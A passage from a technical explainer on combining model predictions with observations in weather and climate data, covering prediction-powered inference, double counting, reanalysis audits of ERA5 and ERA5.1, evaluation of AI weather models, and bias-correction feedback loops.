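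The test used small language models from 2024, and stronger models may predict people's answers better. It still shows that a correction can protect an analysis from bad predictions without making those predictions useful. Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways of dividing 1,000 real answers between improving the language model and making the correction. The error was lowest when they used 200 for the model and 800 for the correction.

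A correct average can hide errors in subgroups. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated diet answers by the same correction, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked. For men it fell from 13.9 to 8.7%, but for women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3%.

*Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis, 2025) presents an algorithm that divides the cases into groups in which the model's errors are similar, calculates a correction for each group, and weights it by the group's share of the unmeasured cases. On six datasets, its intervals were 4 to 20% narrower than those of the tuned method. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more measurements. The algorithm chooses the groups to make the overall average more precise, so an estimate for hill farms would still need enough gauges in the hills.

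*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that, if a model is informative for some kinds of cases and misleading for others, discarding the misleading predictions can give more precise estimates than using all of them. Analysts have to estimate from their measurements which kinds of cases the model is misleading for.

### How this differs from assimilation weights

Assimilation weights assume that the forecast is right on average. Suppose the 100 gauges average 49 mm with a standard error of 1.0 mm, while the 10,000 predictions are biased and average 52 mm with a standard error of 0.09 mm. If an analyst combines them using the assimilation formula, the gauges receive a weight of less than 1%. The result is 51.98 mm, which retains almost all of the bias.

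The analyst could allow for a bias by giving the predictions an expected error of 3 mm. The gauges would then receive a weight of 0.9, giving an estimate of 49.3 mm with a standard error of 0.95 mm. This estimate is reasonable but only slightly more precise than the gauges alone. Prediction-powered inference does better because it compares each reading with the prediction for the same farm, which removes most of the natural variation between farms.

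Assimilation produces a value for every place and hour, whereas prediction-powered inference gives a single summary, such as an average or a trend, and needs measurements that represent the whole population. A weather centre can use assimilation to make a map, and a researcher can then use prediction-powered inference, with gauges withheld from the assimilation, to correct an average calculated from the map. An undetected bias is more damaging in assimilation because errors can build up over repeated cycles.

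### Counting the same observation twice

Prediction-powered inference keeps the measurements separate from the model. In many datasets, measurements and model output are already mixed, so an analyst may use the same observation twice without knowing it.

Suppose a thermometer reading has an error variance of 1, and the makers of a gridded dataset copied that reading into the cell for the same place. If an analyst averages the two values as if they were independent, the stated variance falls to 1/2, but the true variance is still 1. The stated 95% interval is then ±1.39 instead of ±1.96, and it contains the true temperature only about 83% of the time. With three such copies beside the original reading, coverage falls to about 67%.

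Partial copies are more common. In the earlier example with one thermometer, the reading was 14.0 °C with an error of 0.5 °C, and the analysis that included it was 13.6 °C with an error of 0.45 °C. Suppose a user downloads the analysis and combines it with the thermometer reading as if the two were independent. The result is 13.8 °C with a stated error of 0.33 °C. Its true error is 0.46 °C, slightly larger than that of the analysis alone, and the stated 95% interval contains the true temperature about 85% of the time.

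The general formula for combining two estimates includes a term for the error they share:

weight on the thermometer = (V₁ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

Here V₁ is the error variance of the analysis (0.20), V₂ is the thermometer's (0.25), and C is the covariance of their errors. The thermometer's error enters the analysis with a weight of 0.8, so C is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The weight on the thermometer is therefore zero, because the analysis already gives the reading its optimal weight. A user who does not know that the analysis includes this thermometer would set C to zero and get a weight of 0.44.

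The same formula applies to two AI models that have both learned ERA5's errors. Suppose each has an error spread of 4 mm at the rain gauges, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging the two models reduces the spread only to 3.9 mm, so the second model improves accuracy very little. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would expect a spread of 2.8 mm.

With enough measured cases, analysts can estimate this overlap. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct each model against the same gold-standard measurements and calculate how the models' errors vary together. They then choose the weights that give the smallest confidence region for the final answer. The method can detect that two models are alike, but it assumes that the measured cases are separate from the models' training data and from the source datasets. If either model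 learned from those measurements, the results are misleading.

### How satellite teams let users remove the prior

Satellite researchers have a practical way to handle one kind of double counting. A satellite that measures carbon monoxide records radiation, which often does not contain enough information to determine the amount of gas at each height. The calculation therefore starts from a prior estimate, usually a typical value for the place and season or model output, and adjusts it to fit the radiation. The published value, called a retrieval, combines the measurement and the prior.

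For many gases, the producers publish the prior with each retrieval, along with an *averaging kernel*, which shows how far the retrieved value moves when the true value changes by one unit. For a single layer of air, the relationship is

retrieved = prior + A × (true − prior) + noise

where A is the averaging kernel. Suppose the prior is 80 parts per billion, the true amount is 120 and A is 0.4. Ignoring noise, the retrieved value is 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 96. A researcher who compares it directly with a climate model that correctly gives 120 would conclude that the model is 25% too high.

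The averaging kernel, A, allows a fair comparison. The researcher applies the same formula to the climate model's value and gets 80 + 0.4 × (120 − 80) = 96, which matches the retrieved value. In real retrievals, A is a table of numbers, because the retrieved amount at one height also depends on the gas above and below it.

Users can also remove the prior. Subtracting 0.6 × 80 from the retrieved 96 leaves 48, which is 0.4 times the true amount plus noise. An assimilation system can treat 48 as an observation of 0.4 times the carbon monoxide and use its own forecast for the rest. If it treated 96 as a direct measurement of the true amount, the satellite team's prior would pull the analysis towards 80, and the system would count that prior once for each retrieval that shared it.

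Dividing 48 by 0.4 gives 120, but it also multiplies the noise by 2.5. With a full table, the division is often impossible because the radiation contains no information about some heights. Users therefore usually apply the kernel to the model instead of trying to reverse it.

The same arithmetic recovers the thermometer reading from the analysis of 13.6 °C if the user also has the forecast of 12.0 °C and the weight of 0.8: (13.6 − 0.2 × 12.0) / 0.8 = 14.0 °C.

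### What an AI product would need to publish

A network that takes in no forecast still has something like a prior, because its training determines what it produces when the day's observations say little. To let users separate this from the new information, the producers would need to publish:

- the network's output for the same place and day without the local observations
- the response of the output to each observation
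- the identity and expected error of each observation
- the range of changes over which the response stays roughly constant.

In the village example, the system estimated a maximum of 30.8 °C before bias correction, and its share from current observations was 0.6. Suppose that without the 11 station readings it would have given 28.4 °C. The readings then raised the estimate by 2.4 °C. Since 2.4 / 0.6 = 4.0, the readings alone imply a maximum about 4.0 °C above the network's prior, or 32.4 °C. A user with a better first estimate of 29.0 °C from another source could use it in place of the prior and get 29.0 + 0.6 × 3.4 = 31.0 °C. This is approximate, because the producers measured the share with a change of 1 °C and the actual change was four times as large. The output without the readings is also only meaningful if stations were sometimes missing during training, because otherwise an empty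 input is unlike anything the network has learned from.

No averaging kernel can remove what the network learned from a station during training. The producers could instead use cross-fitting, which means training the network five times, leaving out a different fifth of the stations each time. For every station, they would publish the prediction from the version trained without it. Neighbouring stations would need to be left out together, because the network could learn much about one from the other. Any researcher could then compare the predictions with the readings and correct an average for any region they choose. This would take roughly five times as much computation as training once, which may be hard to justify for a very large model.

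For a network trained on ERA5, the best stations for the correction are those that ERA5 never used.

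## Auditing a blended dataset against independent observations

Observations that a dataset never used can show how far the dataset is from the real atmosphere. They are often scarce, however, and some faults already show up in numbers that the producer has. A sensible audit therefore goes in this order:

1. Check whether the innovations are as large as the system assumes.
2. Compare the dataset with observations that the producer left out.
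3. Look for jumps at the dates when the instruments or the production method changed.
4. If the dataset trained an AI model, score the model against something else.

### Step 1: Check the size of the innovations

Suppose a weather centre assumes an error of 1.0 °C for its forecast and 1.0 °C for its thermometers. If these errors are unrelated, their squares add, so the innovations (observation minus forecast) should have a spread of √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.41 °C. The centre then finds a spread of 1.8 °C in 100 innovations. This is unlikely to be chance, because the spread of 100 independent innovations is usually within 0.2 °C of its true value. With only ten innovations, a spread of 1.8 °C could easily arise by chance.

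The centre has understated something, but the spread alone does not reveal what. The squared spread is 3.24 instead of 2.00, and very different pairs of errors add up to that figure:

| What is wrong | Forecast error | Thermometer error | Best weight for the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the forecast is worse than assumed | 1.50 °C | 1.00 °C | 0.69 |
| Only the thermometer is worse than assumed | 1.00 °C | 1.50 °C | 0.31 |
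| Both are worse by the same amount | 1.27 °C | 1.27 °C | 0.50 |

The centre currently uses a weight of 0.5. At that weight the analysis has a true error of 0.90 °C in all three cases, while the centre states 0.71 °C. The test therefore shows that the stated uncertainty is too small, but not whether the centre should give its thermometers more or less weight.

Bias causes a similar problem. If the innovations average +0.5 °C, the thermometers may read 0.5 °C too high or the forecast may be 0.5 °C too cold. If both are 0.5 °C too warm, the average is zero and nothing looks wrong. Analysts should subtract the average before they calculate the spread. Innovations with a root-mean-square size of 1.8 °C and an average of 1.1 °C have a spread of only 1.42 °C around that average, so the assumed error sizes are fine and the problem is entirely bias.

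A real system can attribute such a bias to the wrong source. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 warmed the stratosphere by putting particles into it. ERA-Interim's model did not include these particles, so its forecasts missed part of the warming and the satellite readings looked too warm by comparison. Simmons, Soci and colleagues (2020) explain in *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* that the system treated some of the real warming as a change in the satellites' bias and so underestimated it. ERA5's model includes volcanic particles, and its forecasts match the balloon readings from that period better.

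In 2005 Desroziers and colleagues proposed a way to get more information from the same numbers, which Waller, Dance and Nichols (2017) explain in *On diagnosing observation error statistics with local ensemble data assimilation*. For each observation, the analyst multiplies the innovation by the remaining misfit (the observation minus the analysis), then averages these products over many cases. If the centre's assumptions are correct, the average equals the squared error of the observations. Replacing the misfit with the analysis minus the forecast gives the squared error of the forecast.

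For a single isolated thermometer, this adds very little. At a weight of 0.5, the remaining misfit is always half the innovation, so the products average half of 3.24, or 1.62. That gives an error of 1.27 °C for both the thermometer and the forecast. The result is the same for every row of the table, because the method divides the excess in the proportion that the centre assumed.

Neighbouring observations make the diagnostics useful. Suppose two thermometers stand side by side, so that the forecast makes the same error at both while their own errors are unrelated. A bad forecast then pushes both innovations in the same direction, while bad thermometers do not. If the forecast is at fault, a first calculation gives estimated errors of 1.35 °C for the forecast and 1.19 °C for the thermometers. If the thermometers are at fault, the two estimates are reversed. The analyst can then repeat the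 calculation using these estimates. When the forecast is at fault, the second round gives 1.41 and 1.12 °C, closer to the true values of 1.50 and 1.00 °C.

This depends on the centre being right about which errors neighbouring places share. Waller and colleagues note that the diagnostics are exact only if the assumed errors were already correct, although careful users can still learn from them when they were not. They show that the standard derivation fails for ensemble systems that update each grid point using only the observations within a set distance, although other researchers had already applied the method to such systems. Some of the error estimates can still be recovered, depending on that distance and on how the observations relate to the model's grid. The usual calculation also subtracts the average innovation, so it gives no information about bias.

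### Step 2: Compare the dataset with observations left out of it

An analysis usually fits the observations that went into it, so a good fit to them is weak evidence. A better question is how far the analysis would have been from a reading if the system had not used it. The centre could delete each reading in turn and rerun the assimilation, but for millions of readings this is hopeless. Fortunately, the answer follows from two numbers that the centre can already calculate:

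misfit without the observation = misfit with it / (1 − influence)

Suppose the analysis is 0.4 K from a reading whose influence is 0.5. Without that reading, the analysis would have been 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 K away.

The formula has a short proof. If we replace the reading with the value the analysis would have had without it, the new value agrees with everything else, so the analysis does not change. Moving the value back to the actual reading, a distance *d*, shifts the analysis by influence × *d* and leaves a misfit of (1 − influence) × *d*. Dividing by (1 − influence) gives *d*, the misfit without the observation. The proof requires a linear system with fixed weights, and an error in the reading that is unrelated to the errors in the other readings.

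The same misfit can therefore mean different things, depending on the influence. In the earlier one-thermometer example, the analysis of 13.6 °C was also 0.4 °C from the reading, but the influence was 0.8. The formula gives 2.0 °C, which equals the innovation, as it should when there is only one reading. For the same misfit, the formula gives only 0.47 °C at an influence of 0.15, ECMWF's average in 2003, and 8 °C at an isolated polar station with an influence of 0.95.

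The 0.8 K is a difference between two imperfect values, so it includes the thermometer's own error. The calculation also excludes only the station's current reading, and the forecast still contains earlier ones. Suppose a thermometer always reads 0.5 °C too high, has an influence of 0.6, and the model keeps half of each correction until the next cycle. The forecast at that station soon becomes about 0.19 °C too warm. The leave-one-out misfits then average 0.31 °C, which understates the thermometer's bias by more than a third.

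To avoid this, the centre has to withhold the station from every cycle, which makes the reanalysis less accurate by an amount that varies from place to place. In the one-thermometer example, withholding the reading raises the expected error from 0.45 to 1.0 °C at the station and from 0.89 to 1.0 °C in the nearby village.

A useful test also needs enough stations. If the misfits at withheld stations have a standard deviation of 0.9 °C, detecting a bias of 0.3 °C takes 36 independent stations by the usual two-standard-error criterion, and detecting a bias of 0.1 °C takes 324. Europe has enough stations to withhold that many, but Antarctica doesn't, and the reanalysis is least certain in places like Antarctica.

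AI developers usually withhold years instead of stations. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) trained the ECMWF model of that name, which forecasts two to six weeks ahead, on data from 1979 to 2024. They withheld 2007 to 2011, about 11% of the record. They wanted several years because the events that make such forecasts possible, including sudden warmings of the polar stratosphere, occur only a few times a year at most. Researchers in this field typically test on around twenty years, but that would have removed almost half of the training data.

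AIFS-SUBS was not trained on the ERA5 maps for 2007 to 2011, so Schloer and colleagues can use those maps to test whether the network merely memorised its training data. To test whether ERA5 itself was right in those years, they would need observations that ERA5 had not assimilated.

Independent observations sometimes exist already, which avoids most of the cost of an audit. ECMWF could test its AIFS-DOP reconstruction on observations that neither the reconstruction nor ERA5 had used. Simmons and colleagues had satellite measurements of stratospheric water vapour from 2007 to 2011 that none of the reanalyses in their comparison had assimilated. These showed that air rises through the tropical stratosphere much more slowly than in ERA-Interim or ERA5. They also showed that the upper stratosphere is moister than in the reanalyses, probably because the model turned too little methane into water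 vapour. ECMWF increased the rate of this conversion in its forecasting model in June 2018. Comparing the two reanalyses with each other could not have revealed an error that they shared.

### Step 3: Look for jumps where the observing system changed

A dataset can pass the first two steps for every recent year and still give a false long-term trend. Suppose a model always runs 1.0 °C too cold at some height. In the early years, the few available observations remove a fifth of that error, so the reanalysis is 0.8 °C too cold. Forty years later, observations remove four fifths of it, so the reanalysis is 0.2 °C too cold. The reanalysis therefore shows 0.6 °C of warming, or 0.15 °C per decade, even though the air temperature did not change.

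Sudden changes in the instruments produce steps instead. Simmons and colleagues describe one in ERA-Interim. In August 1998 the system switched to a new type of satellite sensor as its reference for the upper stratosphere, and the global average temperature at the 1 hPa level, nearly 50 km up, rose by about 5 K.

An auditor should ask the producer for the dates of every new satellite, sensor change and production change, then plot the monthly average innovation and look for steps on those dates. Plotting the difference between two reanalyses also helps, because it removes most of the seasonal cycle. At 70 hPa, roughly 18 km up, the global average temperature swings by 2 to 3 K each year, which can easily hide a step of a few tenths of a degree.

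A difference between two reanalyses doesn't show which one is at fault. Three reanalyses seem to spike in late 2013 when plotted relative to ERA-Interim, because a technical problem had briefly kept radio-occultation data out of ERA-Interim. Agreement can also mislead, because reanalyses can share methods. ERA-Interim and two other widely used reanalyses, Japan's JRA-55 and NASA's MERRA-2, all adjust old balloon temperatures with versions of the same scheme. ERA5 uses a different scheme with smaller adjustments for the 1980s, which makes its lower stratosphere warmer in that decade and its long-term cooling slightly larger. When the other three agree with each other but not with ERA5 on how biased the old balloons were, they therefore count as little more than one estimate.

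Balloon records are not an independent check on ERA5, because ERA5 assimilates them. Mitchell (2020) groups two balloon datasets with ERA5 as "the observations" but warns of this overlap.

### The dispute over long-term trends

In *Reanalyses Suitable for Characterizing Long-Term Trends*, Thorne and Vose (2010) wrote that false changes over time made existing reanalyses less useful for estimating long-term trends, and in some cases useless, depending on the region and variable. Several scientists had already called for a "climate quality" reanalysis that would keep these trends accurate. Thorne and Vose welcomed the calls but found that they often contradicted one another about what "climate quality" meant and how to achieve it.

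Their argument starts from a simple description of a reanalysis as the true state of the atmosphere plus an error. The error comes from the observations, the model, the choices that the producers make, and the forecast carried over from the previous cycle. These sources interact, so nobody can separate them afterwards using only the finished reanalysis. Thorne and Vose concluded that producers have to reduce each error before they start, and suggested several changes:

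- use a smaller set of long, stable observation records instead of everything available
- give the assimilation system the raw data together with everything known about each instrument's history
- choose model settings that are least sensitive to changes in the instruments
- run many versions with different reasonable choices, to see how much the trend depends on them.

Thorne and Vose accepted that using fewer observations would make individual days less accurate. The first American reanalysis made the opposite choice and aimed for the most accurate weather on each date.

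Dee, Källén and colleagues (2011), a group that included ECMWF's reanalysis scientists, answered in *Comments on Reanalyses suitable for characterizing long-term trends*. They pointed out that conventional climate records also rest on an incomplete and changing set of observations. They objected to choosing a model to suit the observations, arguing that the laws of physics don't depend on the number of satellites. They also noted that reanalyses already use a lot of information about instrument quality, and planned to publish much more data with their next reanalysis so that users could judge it themselves. Thorne and Vose went through these objections in *Reply*, which Dee and Simmons read before publication to check that it represented them correctly.

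Thorne and Vose conceded the point about physics but argued that it does not cover the approximations for small-scale processes or the settings of the assimilation. Centres tune these to work best with today's dense observations, so they may work badly with those of 1960. Thorne and Vose also defended running many versions, because removing one satellite at a time shows little about what happens when several things change together.

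The sharpest disagreement was about users. Publishing more information helps only people who read it, and in Thorne and Vose's experience of distributing datasets, most users do not. They cited citation counts as evidence. In February 2008 an international conference advised researchers to move from the first American reanalysis to newer ones. That year, the paper describing the old reanalysis still received 898 citations, against 350 for the newer ERA-40. ERA-40 moved ahead only in the first half of 2010, by 209 to 157. Citations lag behind use and may not match it exactly, but the delay is long enough to support the argument. Thorne and Vose wanted a simple, common set of benchmarks that non-experts could use to choose a reanalysis for their purpose.

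### ERA5's lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006

ERA5 later provided a good test of both positions. It uses the same forecasting model throughout, but one of its inputs changes. That input is the forecast's expected errors, called B in the assimilation formula, which combine an estimate from the day's ensemble with a fixed estimate based on long-term statistics. The fixed estimate has a weight of about 85% for the largest weather patterns. Simmons and colleagues explain that ECMWF first derived the fixed estimate from a recent period with plenty of observations. This version gave unacceptably poor results for 1979, so ECMWF made a second one from that year's conditions and used it for 1979 to 1999, keeping the original for 2000 onwards.

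In the original version, a forecast error at one place implied little about errors further away. In the tropical Pacific at 10 hPa, the correlation of temperature errors fell to about 37% over 260 km, compared with 425 km in the 1979 version. ERA5's model runs too cold in the lower stratosphere. Between 2000 and 2006, balloons recorded the warmer air, but each reading corrected only a small area around it. The system also estimates the bias of each satellite sensor as it runs, and the balloons were supposed to keep those estimates accurate. Because the balloons had so little effect, the system treated the satellite readings as too warm and adjusted them towards the cold model.

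During 2006, a new group of satellites called COSMIC began to supply enough radio-occultation data to correct the model, which ended the cold years. Those years had begun with a change in the assumptions, so an auditor who checked only satellite launch dates would have had no reason to look at January 2000.

This error was a cold bias. Tao and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, describe it correctly, but Schloer and colleagues call it a warm bias. Simmons and colleagues found that ERA5's forecasts for the lower stratosphere were substantially colder than the balloon readings in those years, and that its temperatures were out of line with those of three other reanalyses. The model's bias changes from cold to warm at around 20 hPa, which may explain the confusion. The change in 2000 made ERA5 about 3 K warmer at the 5 and 7 hPa levels and about 3 K colder at 1 hPa.

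Describing the cold bias in ERA5's lower stratosphere as warm did no harm to AIFS-SUBS, because the team replaced the affected data with a corrected version instead of adjusting them. Anyone who subtracted the supposed warm bias would have made the error larger. Schloer and colleagues work at ECMWF, which had published a full account of the error six years earlier. Its own staff still got the sign wrong, so Thorne and Vose were probably right that documentation alone does not protect users.

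To make the corrected version, ERA5.1, ECMWF reran 2000 to 2006 with the 1979 version of the fixed error estimates, continuing the production run that had made the earlier years. The new temperatures fit the balloon readings in the lower stratosphere about as well as ERA-Interim's do. ERA5.1 also removes a sudden drop in stratospheric water vapour at the start of 2000, which occurred because air loses more moisture when it rises through a colder layer.

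ERA5.1 is a limited repair. It joins ERA5 reasonably but not perfectly smoothly at the end of 2006, and the combined record still has unreliable global averages for the upper stratosphere in all but about the most recent ten years. When Simmons and colleagues wrote, nobody had explained why temperatures there are so unreliable around 1985. In the lower and middle troposphere, where most weather happens, ERA5 and ERA5.1 are nearly identical.

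Users also have to know that ERA5.1 exists. In June 2020 the US research centre NCAR announced that it was preparing its own copy (Stepaniak 2020, *ERA5.1*). As far as NCAR knew then, ECMWF did not plan to offer ERA5.1 through its main public data store.

### Training a forecasting model on both versions

Correcting seven years of the ERA5 data used to train an AI model ought to change the model's forecasts. Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* with FM-Cast, a network that forecasts the winter stratosphere north of 30°N. Its main task is to predict sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the strong westerly winds around the Arctic break down within days.

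Tao and colleagues evaluated FM-Cast on 18 such events between 1998 and 2024. They trained three networks, each without the block of years used to test it. They then retrained them from scratch with ERA5.1 in place of ERA5 for 2000 to 2006, and compared forecasts made 5 to 20 days ahead.

The corrected data did not improve the forecasts overall, though they changed some of them. The networks trained with ERA5.1 tended to predict stronger winds around the pole, or a weaker or later breakdown. Tao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. Using ERA5.1 for only seven years may create new jumps where it meets ERA5. Also, each training set has only 21 to 23 warmings, so small changes in the data can shift the result.

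The test was also not well suited to detecting the benefit of the correction. Tao and colleagues scored the wind at 10 hPa, where ERA5 and ERA5.1 are almost indistinguishable, while the cold bias was in temperatures lower down. The network tested on 1998 to 2004 had not trained on those years, so the correction changed only 2005 and 2006 in its training data. The result shows that forecasts of rare events can be sensitive to the version of the training data, but it gives little evidence about whether a network trained on ERA5 learns the cold bias. Someone could check that by comparing the network's lower-stratosphere temperatures with radio-occultation measurements.

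### Step 4: Do not grade a model on the data that trained it

Suppose the true rainfall in a region is 100 mm and a reanalysis gives 110 mm. An AI model trained on the reanalysis predicts 109 mm, and a physics-based model predicts 103 mm. Scored against the reanalysis, the AI model is off by 1 mm and the physics-based model by 7 mm. Scored against accurate rain gauges, the AI model is off by 9 mm and the physics-based model by 3 mm.

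*AIMIP Phase 1*, a May 2026 comparison of AI weather and climate models, uses ERA5 for both training and scoring, and acknowledges that ERA5 is an imperfect reference. Six groups submitted eight models. Each model ran five times using historical sea temperatures and sea ice, with slightly different starting points or random choices. The project compared the results with ERA5 and with a conventional physics-based model from the US weather agency NOAA.

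The design guards against memorisation. The models do not train on the last ten years, and the rules ban carbon dioxide concentrations as an input because they rise so steadily that a network can use them to infer the date and learn when particular El Niños happened. Two further sets of runs warm the sea uniformly, by 2 K and 4 K, which takes the models well outside their training data.

The AI models reproduced the historical climate as well as the physics-based model did, but some underestimated the historical warming, and the AI models' results diverged when the sea was warmer. The last two findings are more convincing, because scoring against the training data should make the AI models look better. Their success on the historical climate is harder to interpret because the physics-based model was not trained to match ERA5, so it scores worse wherever it is right and ERA5 is wrong. Nobody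 has observations of a world with a sea 4 K warmer, so those runs can only be compared with other climate models' predictions.

ERA5 still has advantages as a reference. It covers every place and variable. Because all the AI models learned from it, ranking them against one another may also be reasonably fair, but the ranking still favours models that copy ERA5's mistakes.

*MAUSAM* (2025), a study of the South Asian monsoon, tested seven AI forecasting systems, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS, against weather stations, rain gauges and images from geostationary satellites. The models did well on many large-scale features but predicted too little extreme rainfall. Their errors were up to 15 to 45% larger against observations than against reanalysis.

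Part of that gap may come from comparing a station, which measures rain at one point, with a forecast for a whole grid square. Even a perfect forecast would show this mismatch. If the mismatch is uncorrelated with the forecast error, the squares of the two add, so a mismatch 0.57 times as large as the forecast error would raise the measured error by 15%, and one 1.05 times as large would raise it by 45%. Mismatches of that size are plausible for monsoon rain, which can fall heavily on one village and miss the next.

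An evaluator can separate the two effects by scoring ERA5 against the same stations, as if it were another forecast. If ERA5 differs from the gauges by nearly as much as the AI models do, much of the difference must come from either ERA5's own errors or the mismatch in scale. Averaging several gauges within one grid square then shows which, because it reduces the mismatch but not ERA5's error for that square.

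## Finding and breaking feedback loops

An audit needs observations that the model has not influenced. A feedback loop removes that independence by feeding some of the model's output back into the same model, its successor or the test data. Loops are hard to notice because quality is usually measured by agreement between model and data, and inside a loop that agreement can improve while both become less accurate.

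People create feedback loops in four main ways. They correct observations towards the model, discard observations that don't fit it, train one model on the output of another, and repeat that training over several generations.

### Correcting satellite data towards the model

Satellite readings often have biases large enough to spoil a forecast. Most large weather centres remove them with variational bias correction, or VarBC. The correction for each sensor is a short formula with terms such as the viewing angle and the thickness of certain layers of air. In every assimilation cycle, the system re-estimates the formula's coefficients along with its estimate of the weather, by comparing the readings with the model and all the other observations.

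The method works well in daily forecasting. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, adopted it for its global model in March 2016. In trials, errors in one-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height fell by 7.1% in the northern hemisphere and 5.9% in the southern (Eyre, 2017, *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*). However, the trials measured these errors against analyses that also contain the corrected readings.

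A simple case shows the danger. Suppose the background is 1.0 K too warm on average at some height. The analysis gives a weight of 0.6 to the background, 0.3 to satellite data and 0.1 to anchor observations, such as balloon readings, which the centre trusts enough to use without correcting them towards the model. Average errors combine with the same weights:

analysis bias = 0.6 × background bias + 0.3 × satellite bias + 0.1 × anchor bias

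If the satellites and the anchors are both right on average, the analysis is 0.6 K too warm, and the satellite readings are 0.6 K colder than it. The centre has no true temperature to compare the readings with, so VarBC treats most of this gap as a fault in the instrument and raises them. If it raised them by the full 0.6 K, the next analysis would be 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 K too warm, and the two after that would be 0.83 K and 0.85 K too warm.

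The process stops when the satellites agree on average with the analysis. At that point the satellite bias equals the analysis bias, so

analysis bias × (1 − w_satellite) = w_b × background bias

The three weights add up to 1, which gives

analysis bias = background bias × w_b / (w_b + w_anchor)

Here that is 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86 K. With no anchors, the fraction is 1 and the whole 1.0 K remains.

| | At the start | After the corrections settle |
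|---|---|---|
| Average gap between satellites and analysis | 0.60 K | 0 |
| Average gap between anchors and analysis | 0.60 K | 0.86 K |
| True bias of the analysis | 0.60 K | 0.86 K |

Satellites supply most of the data, so an overall measure of fit would improve while the analysis got worse. The problem would show up only in the fit to the anchor observations, and a centre that looked at those alone might well suspect that the balloon data were wrong.

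The formula no longer contains the satellite weight, so the analysis would have the same 0.86 K bias if the centre used no satellite data and kept the other two weights in the same proportion. Corrected satellite readings still show the boundaries between air masses, but they no longer provide information about the average temperature.

The calculation holds the background bias at 1.0 K, whereas in practice each analysis becomes the starting point for the next background. Eyre (2016), in *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems*, studied the full cycle with a single variable. Between analyses, the forecast drifts back towards the model's own biased climate. After many cycles, the result is

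background bias / model bias = γ(1 − w_satellite) / [γ(1 − w_satellite) + w_anchor]

where γ measures the speed of the drift and is about 0.1 per cycle if the model returns to its own climate in about three days. The formula for the analysis has γ × w_b on top and the same lower half. Dividing one by the other gives w_b / (w_b + w_anchor), so the simple case agrees with Eyre's.

Eyre gave the satellites and the anchors weights of 0.2 each to imitate the Met Office's global system. These weights leave 29% of the model's bias in the background and 21% in the analysis, an effect Eyre describes as larger than expected. With truly unbiased satellites, the figures would be 20% and 12%. Raising the satellites' weight to 0.3 and lowering the anchors' to 0.1 leaves 41% in the background and 35% in the analysis. Adding satellites without adding anchors can therefore make the average less accurate.

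An older method, which corrects the readings against the background instead of the analysis, is slightly worse. With Eyre's weights, it leaves 27% of the model's bias in the analysis.

### Where and when anchors help

In a real atmosphere, temperature varies from place to place, and the anchor observations may be in the wrong places. Francis, Fowler and colleagues (2023), in *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction*, derived the theory for many variables and tested it on a 40-variable toy atmosphere. Anchors reduce the contamination of the satellite bias correction by model bias only if the model has a similar bias where the anchors are and where the satellites are looking. If the anchors and satellites observe different places, the assimilation system must also assume that background errors in those places are strongly correlated. Otherwise, the anchors' information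 doesn't reach the satellite correction.

Anchors can even make bias corrections worse. Suppose the model is too warm over land but accurate over the sea, and most balloons fly from land. If the system assumes that errors over land and sea are strongly correlated, it can transfer the land bias to the corrections for satellite readings over the sea. Francis and colleagues also name humidity in the upper troposphere as a weak point, because balloons measure it sparsely and models are known to get it wrong.

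They also ran the toy system for 200 cycles with a model whose driving force was 10% too strong. The bias in the weather levelled off after about 20 cycles, but the bias in the satellite correction took about 90, or roughly four weeks at about 7.5 hours per cycle. A trial of a week or two would have ended while the correction was still drifting.

The timing of anchor observations also matters. In 4D-Var, the model runs through a window of several hours, and its bias builds up on the way. *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) shows that anchors near the end of the window are usually the most useful for the satellite correction, because they reveal the most accumulated bias. But very precise late anchors can distort the estimate of the weather at the start of the window, since the system has to begin from a wrong state to reach the right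 one. In one arrangement with imprecise anchors, by the third cycle the corrections were moving the satellite readings away from the truth on average.

The same paper explains why centres may undervalue anchors. To rank observations, centres commonly calculate how much each type reduced the error of the next forecast. By this measure, satellites sometimes ranked above anchors in the toy system. Yet when Fowler and colleagues halved each type in turn, losing anchors always did more damage. Anchors keep the satellite corrections accurate over many cycles, and this benefit doesn't show up when each forecast is assessed separately. Scoring the forecasts against analyses instead of the known truth also made the loss of anchors look less serious. A centre that closed balloon stations because of such rankings could damage its satellite data without seeing the damage in its scores.

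Dee, in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation*, says there is no general method for telling a biased model from a biased instrument without a true reference or some independent assumption about the model and the data. Sometimes the assumption is easy to defend. For one satellite channel that senses the air nearly 50 km up, the average gap between readings and forecasts varied by 5 to 7 K over each year. Dee attributes this to the model, which had known seasonal errors at that height, and other instruments supported the satellite readings.

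Machine learning may make the separation harder. *Learning Data-driven Surrogate and Correction Models for Satellite Observations* (2026) proposes a network that corrects RTTOV, a program that calculates the radiation a satellite should record for a given state of the atmosphere. The paper warns that the learned correction may combine errors in the radiation calculation with mismatches of scale and faults in processing the readings. If RTTOV's input temperatures come from a biased forecast, the network would probably learn that bias too. A network can imitate complicated patterns of model error that a VarBC formula with a handful of terms cannot.

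### Rejecting readings that differ too much from the forecast

Weather centres have to discard some readings because instruments fail and people mistype numbers. A station in an Alpine valley can also look wrong because the model's smoothed terrain puts the ground much higher than it is. The standard check compares each reading with the short-range forecast and rejects it if the gap is too large. This works badly when the error is in the forecast.

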